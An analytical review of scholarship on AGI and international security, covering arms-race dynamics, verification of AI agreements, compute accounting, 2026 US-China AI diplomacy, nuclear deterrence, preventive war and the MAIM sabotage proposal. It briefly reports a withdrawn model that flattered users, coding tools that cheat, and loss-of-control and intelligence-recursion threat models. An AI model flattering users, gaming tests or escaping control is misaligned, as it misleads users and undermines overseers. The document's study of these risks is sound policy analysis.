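Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far along their rivals are or what they intend. Drawing on the security dilemma, she worries that uncertain states will fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy. Her example is the early Cold War, when deep uncertainty coincided with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that quick, visible progress would shorten the ambiguous period and make governments' expectations of each other steadier.

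She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, trace the effects of sanctions or a blockade, and see how a rival might interpret a military move. Governments could keep their systems separate as long as they shared some standards for inputs and tests. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences of an action would give diplomats a starting point for talks.

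The Cold War offers weaker support than it seems to for the view that better information about rivals' capabilities makes arms races safer. In October 1961 the United States, having learned how far behind the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons, announced its lead publicly. A year later there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and many historians think Khrushchev put them there partly to close the gap. *Racing to the Precipice* reaches a similar result, that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's capabilities.

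Kreps also acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may lose out, that China might prefer secrecy, and that governments might trust a flawed simulation too much. She answers that transparency can come in small steps, through published evaluations, hardware audits, and records of computing and energy use. That is plausible, but her argument then depends much more on visibility than on speed, because a fast race that companies and governments run in secret would achieve little of what she wants.

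Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is itself the problem. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Companies once held finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks to test them. More efficient testing could explain some of that change, but if it explained all of it, companies should have been fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding tools shipped with a known tendency to cheat.

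Brundage fears four kinds of crisis: a war that automated systems escalate before people can step in, an attack to stop a rival's AI program, a catastrophic attack by terrorists or criminals, and loss of control over an advanced system. Rushing makes each more likely. Kreps worries mainly that governments will misread each other, so both can be right about the risks they describe. They also disagree about timing, since Kreps expects AGI to be decades away and Brundage expected most of it by the end of 2027.

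The collection's editors think the dispute depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure, and whether that pressure also makes openness less likely. Researchers could study the first question by comparing how long companies test their models, and how many known flaws they leave in, when a competitor is close behind and when it isn't. They could study the second by tracking whether companies publish less about their models as competition increases. To test Kreps's side, they could examine whether governments' private estimates of each other's AI become more accurate after public releases, and whether governments then behave more calmly. That evidence is much harder to get because the estimates are secret.

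Events in 2026 partly support each of these views. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that a leading company can still choose to wait, though it waited only about two months. The US and Chinese governments began talking about AI risks during a year of very fast progress, as Kreps might have hoped, but neither slowed down.

### The dead zone

Even if two governments both wanted to limit AI, each would need to verify that the other was complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that most agreements fail over verification. Inspectors need enough access to catch cheating, but what they see can also help their own side plan an attack. An agreement is possible only if catching a cheat requires less access than would endanger an honest state.

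Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since argued that the prospects for arms control depend on whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Warships are easy to tell from cargo ships, so inspectors don't need to see much. Nuclear technology is harder to distinguish, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or for a bomb, but it has few uses elsewhere in the economy or the armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can tolerate the visit.

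Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread. To find out whether a model serves an army or a logistics company, inspectors might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how people use it. This is the information that governments and companies most want to hide. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

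They also expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. A ship without a crew needs no cabins, so a cargo vessel with hidden missile launchers would be harder to spot. An army could turn farm drones into scouts by changing their software. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the combatants quickly armed commercial drones, and AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours.

### An AI cartel

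Vaynman and Volpe allow that governments could still act, noting that political choices have made technologies easier to tell apart before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept their rockets above ground and built them to carry heavy loads. These choices made the difference visible, though nobody made them to help inspectors.

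Governments could deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest digital watermarks that identify a system as military, special chips, separate networks, and a requirement that military systems record their reasoning in a form people can follow. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards, audit its members, and refuse military AI technology to countries that didn't comply. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports.

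Supporters of a cartel prefer it to the alternatives because no single country controls enough of the technology to dictate terms. American limits on chip exports, for instance, didn't stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from building competitive models. A deal between Washington and Beijing alone would leave out other governments and, more importantly, the companies. Those companies might join for commercial reasons if governments paid more for certified systems, shut non-members out of valuable markets and helped members with the cost of compliance.

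A watermark identifies a military system only if the state is honest, since a dishonest state would leave it off and call the system civilian. To catch this, inspectors would have to examine unmarked systems, which puts them back in the dead zone. Special hardware has the same problem if ordinary chips work nearly as well.

Vaynman and Volpe list the conditions under which states would not benefit from cheating on the cartel. A secret lead must be short and bring only a small advantage, and the rules must not expose company secrets. They also assume that reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its rivals, but many of the people urging governments to race believe it would. If leaders come to share that belief, the cartel will collapse when its members need it most.

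### Counting computing power

Brundage is more hopeful about inspection than Vaynman and Volpe, largely because he wants inspectors to check whether the most advanced systems, military or civilian, meet basic standards of safety and security, rather than whether a system is military. If the same rule covers every large training run, inspectors don't need to know what the model is for, which removes half of the dead-zone problem.

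Training an advanced model takes many specialized chips, housed in large data centers that use a lot of electricity. Nvidia designs most of the chips, a few firms such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines those manufacturers rely on. Each chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has can work out the most computing it could have done and ask it to account for the total. Brundage calls the unexplained part "dark compute" and thinks an agreement could work if that part were small enough.

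How small the unaccounted share of computation must be depends on the algorithms. A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and busy 40% of the time, performs about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If its owner can account for 95% of them, about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> are unaccounted for, which is too few to train a forbidden model that needs 10<sup>26</sup>. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth, the hidden operations are enough, and inspectors have to account for about 97% of the total to rule the model out. The figures are invented, but every improvement in algorithms makes the same hidden share more useful.

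Brundage concedes that knowing where the chips are isn't enough for verification, because a country can run a data center abroad and observers can learn little about the work inside from the outside of a building. He hopes for hardware that could confirm certain facts about a model, such as that its safeguards are unchanged, without revealing the model itself. Researchers have not yet made such methods reliable enough for rivals to depend on for their security. He would start now, because past arms control agreements took years of technical research and negotiation.

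He would also reward states and companies that comply and punish those that don't, by controlling access to advanced chips and, if necessary, switching chips off remotely. This works only while the violator depends on someone else's chips. China is building its own supply, and tighter American export controls give it more reason to do so. The United States may not be able to keep using chips both to slow China down and to bargain over safety rules for long.

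Brundage sees three areas where rivals might agree: keeping people in charge of AI, protecting the most advanced models from theft, and stopping models from helping anyone build weapons of mass destruction. Neither the United States nor China gains if the other loses control of its systems. But a shared interest doesn't guarantee that states will comply with an agreement. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program.

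### Diplomacy in 2026

Brundage remarks that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them. The two leading AI powers have started earlier. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. In July, Chow's (2026) *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* quoted former American officials who valued the talks because they could show Washington how far Chinese AI had come and where it was vulnerable.

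China and the United States held the first session of their dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries' leaders met again in Washington later that month and agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the summit left the competition over technology unresolved.

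In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had agreed to the channel but had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. His reasoning is close to the kind Brundage warned about.

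An incident channel avoids the dead zone because it needs no inspectors. If an AI system began attacking networks in both countries, a quick message could stop each government from blaming the other, which is the kind of misreading that worries Kreps. But the sender has to notice the incident and be willing to admit it. An honest warning might also reveal a secret capability, so governments may be least willing to report the most serious incidents. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

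Trump and Xi met for a third time in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described a narrower agreement that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, but he mentioned no way of checking this. Checking would be very hard, because satellites cannot show whether an officer studies a machine's recommendation or approves it in two seconds.

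In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent insisted that the competition would not affect the military agreement. He may be right, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while competing almost everywhere else. But those agreements covered missiles and launchers that each side could count by satellite.

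Britain wants to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The independent checks would be the hardest to negotiate and the most valuable, because they could give governments evidence of each other's precautions as well as their progress. Governments would have to agree on what inspectors may see inside a company's data center, and the companies would have to let them in.

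## Nuclear deterrence and the incentive to strike first

The superpowers negotiated limits on their weapons during the Cold War, but they relied mainly on deterrence to avoid fighting each other. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something, either by making the act look futile (*denial*) or by threatening harm that would outweigh the gain (*punishment*). Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on Thomas Schelling to explain what makes a threat work. The rival has to understand the threat, believe it, and value what it would lose. It also has to believe that it will be left alone if it complies, since a state that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

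Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of punishment. A state once had to beat an enemy's army before it could do much damage to the enemy's cities, but missiles can fly over the army, and no state can reliably stop a large number of them. Peace between nuclear states therefore depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither can win by striking first, and neither has to rush to use its weapons in a crisis, because enough of them would survive an attack.

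A state is safer when its rival's nuclear weapons, as well as its own, could survive a surprise attack. A government that expects to lose its missiles in such an attack has a reason to launch them at the first warning, which may be a false alarm. Its rival knows this and so has a reason to strike first.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, uses North Korea to show how much second-strike capability changed international politics. The country has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state needed a powerful ally to survive, but today the United States cannot safely invade it, despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win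 the auction if it cares more, and Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

If nuclear deterrence still holds in a world with AGI, a country that gets AGI first may become much richer without being able to conquer or even bully a nuclear-armed rival. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if AI can take away the rival's second strike, the leader could dominate everyone else. The stakes of the AI race depend heavily on whether deterrence would survive.

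### Could AGI make a first strike work?

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI could not make a disarming first strike possible. An attacker would have to destroy almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop almost all of those that survived. This would require finding submarines, missile trucks, aircraft and hidden stores at the same moment, and then hitting them. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because they see every day where it fails, but an attacker could not learn this way because a first strike happens only once.

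Destroying all of a country's nuclear forces in a first strike is very difficult. Suppose the country has 200 separate nuclear targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 87%. The attacker also has to know that the 99% figure is correct. An AI system could estimate it from simulations, but without tests its owner couldn't tell whether the estimate was good.

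The defender can also make the problem harder:

- **Randomizing.** A commander who picks a submarine's route by flipping a coin in private gives a computer nothing to predict until the order goes out.
- **Decoys.** Every fake launcher that sensors can't tell from a real one is another target to hit.
- **Air gaps.** Engineers can cut the systems that control nuclear weapons off from outside networks more strictly than they do now. Codes printed on paper can protect the radio links that remain.
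- **Other ways to deliver a bomb.** A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities along the routes drug traffickers use, or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defenses altogether.

People who expect more from AGI can always reply that it would find the smuggled bombs too, or blackmail the officers who guard the codes. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if people assume AGI can do anything physics allows, they can imagine endless threats and have no way to choose among policies. Racing to get it first would not make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. The only rational policy would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere, by force if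 necessary.

He proposes starting instead with what AGI could not do. It could not exceed the speed of light, predict a coin flip without information it has no way to get, or say whether two countries will be at war in two years. It could design a better drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle disputes between agencies.

The complaint is fair against claims that have no limits, but Fearon's own list mixes firm limits with guesses. The limits set by physics and private coin flips are firm. The claim that an AI system could not catch smugglers is only a judgment about what seems plausible today, and such forecasts about AI have often been wrong. Fearon also considers only what states could do with AGI, and says he has no considered view on AI systems with aims of their own.

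### More data and more confusion

Edward Geist of RAND made a more technical case in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). American generals had hoped since the 1990s that enough sensors and computers would let them see everything on a battlefield. Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) explains Geist's two reasons for thinking this will never happen.

The data may be wrong, because a sensor can fail and an enemy can plant false reports. An analyst therefore needs some theory about which data to ignore. More data can't supply that theory, because the new data may be just as unreliable.

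The other reason comes from computer science. Many different situations at sea could produce the same sensor readings, and the work of identifying the real one can grow much faster than the data. If a satellite detects 20 objects in the ocean on one pass and 20 on the next, there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to match the two sets. Programs can find the best match for two passes without checking every possibility, but for three or more, no known method finds it quickly in every case. A faster computer helps only a little when each new batch of readings multiplies the possibilities.

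Lin admires the book but points out two gaps in this argument. First, the computer science results apply to the worst case, and a real ocean may never be that confusing. Most of the 20 objects will be too far apart to be the same submarine, so a program can discard nearly all the matches at once. Second, an attacker may not need the best answer, and an approximate one often takes far less computation. If a few warheads can cover the patrol area, the attacker only needs to know roughly where the submarine is.

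Geist's third point, that the defender reacts, is probably the strongest and doesn't depend on computer science. The defender knows its own submarines and can test a new disguise against its own sensors, while the attacker has to guess it. AI should help with disguise too. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", which a review in Insight Turkey describes as combinations of deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine. If nine convincing drones accompanied each real submarine, an attacker would have to track and destroy ten times as many objects.

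In the past, countries reacted in time to new defenses. When rivals built defenses against ballistic missiles, designers put several warheads on each missile, and when radar exposed bombers, pilots flew low and jammed the radar. But these countries and their rivals had similar technology, so the cases are weaker evidence about a country whose rival is years ahead.

### The case that AI could disarm a rival

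Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, assumes a gap in AI capabilities between states. He accepts that a first strike would be very hard. The attacker would have to suppress a launch on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, and intercept any missiles still launched in retaliation, all at once. Its leaders would also have to overcome their horror of killing millions of people. Pimpale argues that none of this is physically impossible but that it has been too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware to a tenth.

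Large fleets of radar satellites could search the oceans for the faint wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface in some conditions. Other satellites could use pulses of light to find submarines down to about 200 meters in clear weather. Satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow each one after it was found. The radar satellites could also locate mobile launchers on land. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target missiles that survived a first strike. Very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from an attack to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to order it.

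Missile defense answers part of Fearon's argument, because the attacker no longer needs to destroy everything. With the same 200 targets, if each survivor fires one missile and the defense stops 90% of them, the odds change a great deal:

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 87% |
| 99% | 2 | 18% |
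| 99.9% | 0.2 | 2% |

An attacker that could count on the bottom row might be tempted to strike first. But retaliation is nearly certain in the top row and a gamble in the middle one, and an attacker that has never tested the system may not know which row it is in. The system's failures would probably not be independent, since one wrong assumption about how submarines hide could let most of them survive. Each submarine also carries many missiles, so a single survivor could do far more damage than the table reflects.

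Pimpale's example overstates the argument about cost. In it, a missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the cost of the interceptor that stops it from $10 million to $100,000. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he predicts a tenfold one, which would only make the two cost the same. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale thinks some of it can, since a navigation sensor that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

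Equal costs could still favor the attacker if AI had made it much richer. The larger problem is that the satellites, drones and interceptors would take years to build, partly in public view, and the lead in AI would have to last that long. So far, models that anyone can download have trailed the leading ones by some months, and a rival with slightly older AI would also build its decoys and submarines more cheaply if it had enough chips. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues instead that nuclear weapons only give a state without a comparable AI industry more time, and that this state will fall behind faster than it can adapt.

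Fearon's argument is therefore strong for the United States, Russia and China, which have large and varied nuclear forces. It is weaker for small arsenals. North Korea's arsenal, his preferred example, may be one of the easiest for an AI-equipped attacker to find and destroy.

### Command systems and hasty reactions

Attackers could also target the communications that carry a launch order. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that ordinary software contains many unknown flaws. Pimpale doubts that AI could take over a country's early warning system, but thinks it could confuse or delay the system. Submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory can cover 2,000 km in about 10 minutes, so even a short delay could let them destroy missiles in silos before those can be launched. A delay matters less for submarines at sea, which can wait to fire. Fearon adds that cutting communications disarms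 a country only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to find and destroy the weapons.

A government that fears losing contact with its forces may arrange for them to retaliate without its orders. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing down launch authority if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that its forces would strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. Some American analysts want a similar AI-enabled system for the United States. These measures make retaliation more certain but leave less time to identify a false alarm.

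Writers who disagree about first strikes largely agree that the way people and governments respond to AI could be dangerous. Fearon expects states to restore their second-strike capability if AI weakens it, and warns that the new weapons and postures may themselves be dangerous. Pimpale expects governments to build more weapons and shorten their decision times before any satellite fleet is finished. RAND warned in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) that the main hazard was AI encouraging people to take apocalyptic risks, not machines starting a war by themselves.

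The Modern War Institute essay notes that uncertainty can also be stabilizing. A government that can't tell whether its first strike would work has a reason to buy more weapons, but also a reason not to launch one.

### Why a declining state might attack

A state may also attack because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so they should be able to agree on roughly what each would get from a war without fighting one. He found two main reasons why they fail. States hide and bluff about their strength and resolve, and they face the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because a state that will grow stronger can't bind itself to honor the bargain later.

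Suppose states A and B are competing over something worth 1 today and a total of 4 in later years. If they fight now, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and the winner keeps everything. War is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 to A, minus A's losses from fighting. B is about to gain a large advantage from AI, and A expects to get only 0.3 of the value in later years once B has it. B can offer A at most all of today's value, so peace is worth at most 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 to A. A does better by fighting if its losses from fighting are less than 0.8.

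Both would prefer a deal to war. If B could bind itself to give A 0.6 of everything, now and later, A would get 3 and B would get 2, which is what each would expect from a war if fighting caused no losses. But once B is stronger, nobody can make it keep the promise, and A knows this.

Nuclear weapons change the result by increasing how much A could lose by attacking. If retaliation would mean a loss of 20 for A, a 4% chance of it is an expected loss of 0.8, which is enough to cancel the gain from attacking. A second strike therefore doesn't have to be certain to deter a preventive war, which is why it would matter so much if A came to believe that AI had eliminated the possibility of one.

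The threat is less effective at deterring smaller attacks. Suppose A could sabotage B's data centers, with a 25% chance of preventing the shift and keeping A's share of later stakes at 0.6. The attempt is worth 0.25 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.3 to A. If the sabotage takes few resources and A thinks B either won't find out who did it or won't start a nuclear war over it, A has a reason to try.

Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism produces *preemptive* attacks, which a state makes because it thinks its rival is about to strike. The state fears losing power within minutes, rather than over years as in a preventive war.

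### Beliefs about AGI

The 0.3 in the example is only A's estimate. If B's AI would in fact have left A with 0.55 of each later stake, A starts a war to prevent an advantage that B would not have gained. Peace would have been worth up to 3.2 to A, and war could not have been better for A than peace, however small the losses from fighting.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller's main argument is that whether governments attack depends more on what they believe about AGI than on what it can do. Even if Fearon is right that a first strike won't work, a frightened government might still act because it believes its rival will soon be able to carry one out.

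RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government during a crisis over AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who believed AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of a war, but the link between their beliefs and their advice is what we would expect from Mueller's argument.

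*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It finds war relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The commitment problem offers one explanation. For example, a monopolist that has a 0.9 chance of winning a war today and expects a 0.5 chance later would fight at any cost below 1.5. A state that is behind and expects an equal drop, from 0.5 to 0.1, would fight only at a cost below 1.1, because its chance of winning is lower to begin with.

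"Low" is a judgment about politics, since no state has ever been in this position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a game and finds that they sabotage each other if they play only once. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each has to consider what the other will do next.

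Much of this disagreement is about how suddenly AGI would shift power. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to come in many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or armies. That would make a preventive war less tempting, because a stronger state can compensate a rival for a small loss of power. In the example, if A expected its share to fall only from 0.6 to 0.5, peace would be worth up to 3, and A would not gain by going to war. Mazarr also thinks that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual. Mueller suggests that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and put them to better use.

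Fast progress since then makes the gradual view somewhat harder to hold, at least for software, though it remains more plausible for submarines and satellites. Attacks on AI infrastructure have also become less hypothetical. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, and analysts in Washington have begun to publicly discuss preventive strikes on Chinese data centers.

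The newsletter Import AI concluded from RAND's work that leaders may be more likely to attack if they believe AGI will be enormously powerful. This is uncomfortable for people who hold that belief and want leaders to share it.

### Protect, threaten, reassure

Attacks on AI development could target chip factories, power lines, AI models or researchers, and they range from missile strikes to quiet sabotage and assassination. Mueller groups the ways to prevent such attacks under three headings.

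A state can *protect* its AI industry so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, which is deterrence by denial. It can disperse data centers, hide or harden them, and keep spare capacity. This doesn't depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat, but the state must pay the whole cost in advance, and an attacker will look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller also counts striking the rival's weapons before it can use them as denial, though this could easily start the war it was meant to prevent. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) focuses on protection without such strikes. Its aim is for the United States to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first.

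A state can try to protect its AI program by threatening to punish an attacker. The United States and China both have nuclear forces that would make any state hesitate before bombing their data centers. But the threat of a nuclear response isn't credible against small attacks, and the victim of a secret attack may not know whom to punish. A threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, since it might accept the loss of its own AI program if its rival lost a better one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using sabotage itself as the deterrent threat, under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

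Finally, the leading state can *reassure* its rival, so that doing nothing looks better than attacking. Mueller recalls that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position was hopeless otherwise. A government that expects to lose the AI race for good might reason the same way, and threats alone won't deter it if it already thinks it is doomed. The leading state could share some of the technology or its profits, or let outsiders observe its projects. But the commitment problem applies here too, since a state that is generous today may not be generous once it has AGI. Mueller therefore prefers benefits that continue for as long as both sides behave well. Lonergan adds that AI can make reassurance harder if a state hands its retaliation to automated systems that act too fast for anyone to call them off.

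These approaches conflict with one another. A state can't make its data centers invulnerable and also leave them exposed to show that it means no harm. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear but also improve the rival's weapons, and the forces that make a threat credible could also carry out an attack. A few measures avoid this conflict because they threaten nobody, such as keeping spare capacity and being able to identify who was behind an act of sabotage.

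Mueller also advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, because a nervous rival may believe it. The US government has limited control over what people expect from AGI. AI companies have much more influence, and they attract investors by promising as much as they can.

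## Strategists' criticisms of grand strategies from the AI safety community

A grand strategy is a plan for how a state should use all its resources, including its army, economy, diplomacy and science, to stay secure over the long run. America's grand strategy during the Cold War was containment, which meant stopping Soviet power from spreading without fighting the Soviet Union directly. Diplomats and strategists usually write such plans, but since 2024 people who worry about AI safety have written several, partly because technical research alone may not be enough. A company that knows how to make its AI safer may still skip the work if its government fears losing to China.

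They also thought that nobody else was preparing to handle superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2024 that no "crack team" was coming to handle it and that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was about to happen, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that governments needed a strategy for superintelligence, as they had once needed one for nuclear weapons, and strategists at RAND replied that month.

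### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other plans. They argue that leaving AI companies alone would not address terrorism, theft or loss of control. In their view, a voluntary moratorium would have no way to stop participants from cheating, and an American crash program to get superintelligence first would be hard to hide and would alarm China.

Their own plan has three parts. *Nonproliferation* means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. *Competitiveness* means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. The third part is deterrence through MAIM, which Mazarr calls the linchpin.

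Under MAIM, each state's spies watch the other's AI projects. If they find one that could give the rival lasting dominance, or that could escape control, their government sabotages it. It would start with covert action and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, then threats against non-AI targets. A rival that expects this should hold back or negotiate.

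Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They think it could turn a lead of a few months into an unbeatable one, and that a full recursion would by default lead to loss of control.

The paper predicts that frightened states will sabotage each other's projects anyway, and recommends that governments make this sabotage less chaotic. They could agree on the steps of escalation in advance, build data centers away from cities, and let inspectors in. The recommendation could be right even if the prediction is wrong, and in several exchanges in the debate, one side is discussing the prediction while the other is discussing the recommendation.

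### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) questioned whether MAIM would be stable. Mazarr later argued that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because it makes striking first the policy, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to do so successfully.

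In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, an attack that everyone can see coming, a known culprit, and a shared understanding of the rules. They have doubts about the other three.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025) argues that critics apply the wrong test to MAIM. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. An anonymous attack stops a project just as well as an attributed one, so it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur. The paper compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and says MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can build something more stable.

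This answers the point about culprits and most of the point about retaliation. But it also gives up the time that a secure second strike allows for checking a warning, because under MAIM a government that waits may lose its only chance to act. The comparison with Iran is not encouraging either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and China both do.

### What spies can see

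Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments would often misjudge how far a rival's AI had advanced. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Spies can count chips and photograph data centers, but better algorithms, which are harder to observe, can matter as much as either. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them.

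Arnold adds that at least a dozen American labs develop advanced models, some of them at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service would have a lot to monitor. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to plant false reports that make it look further behind. And a spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too, so the victim cannot tell which the spy is there to do.

Even good intelligence analysis would produce many false alarms, because most large AI projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose a state watches 20 foreign projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. If its analysts recognize a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless project 10% of the time, they will raise on average 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms will be false. The analysts would have to cut their error rate on harmless projects to 1%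 to reduce the share of false alarms to about one in six.

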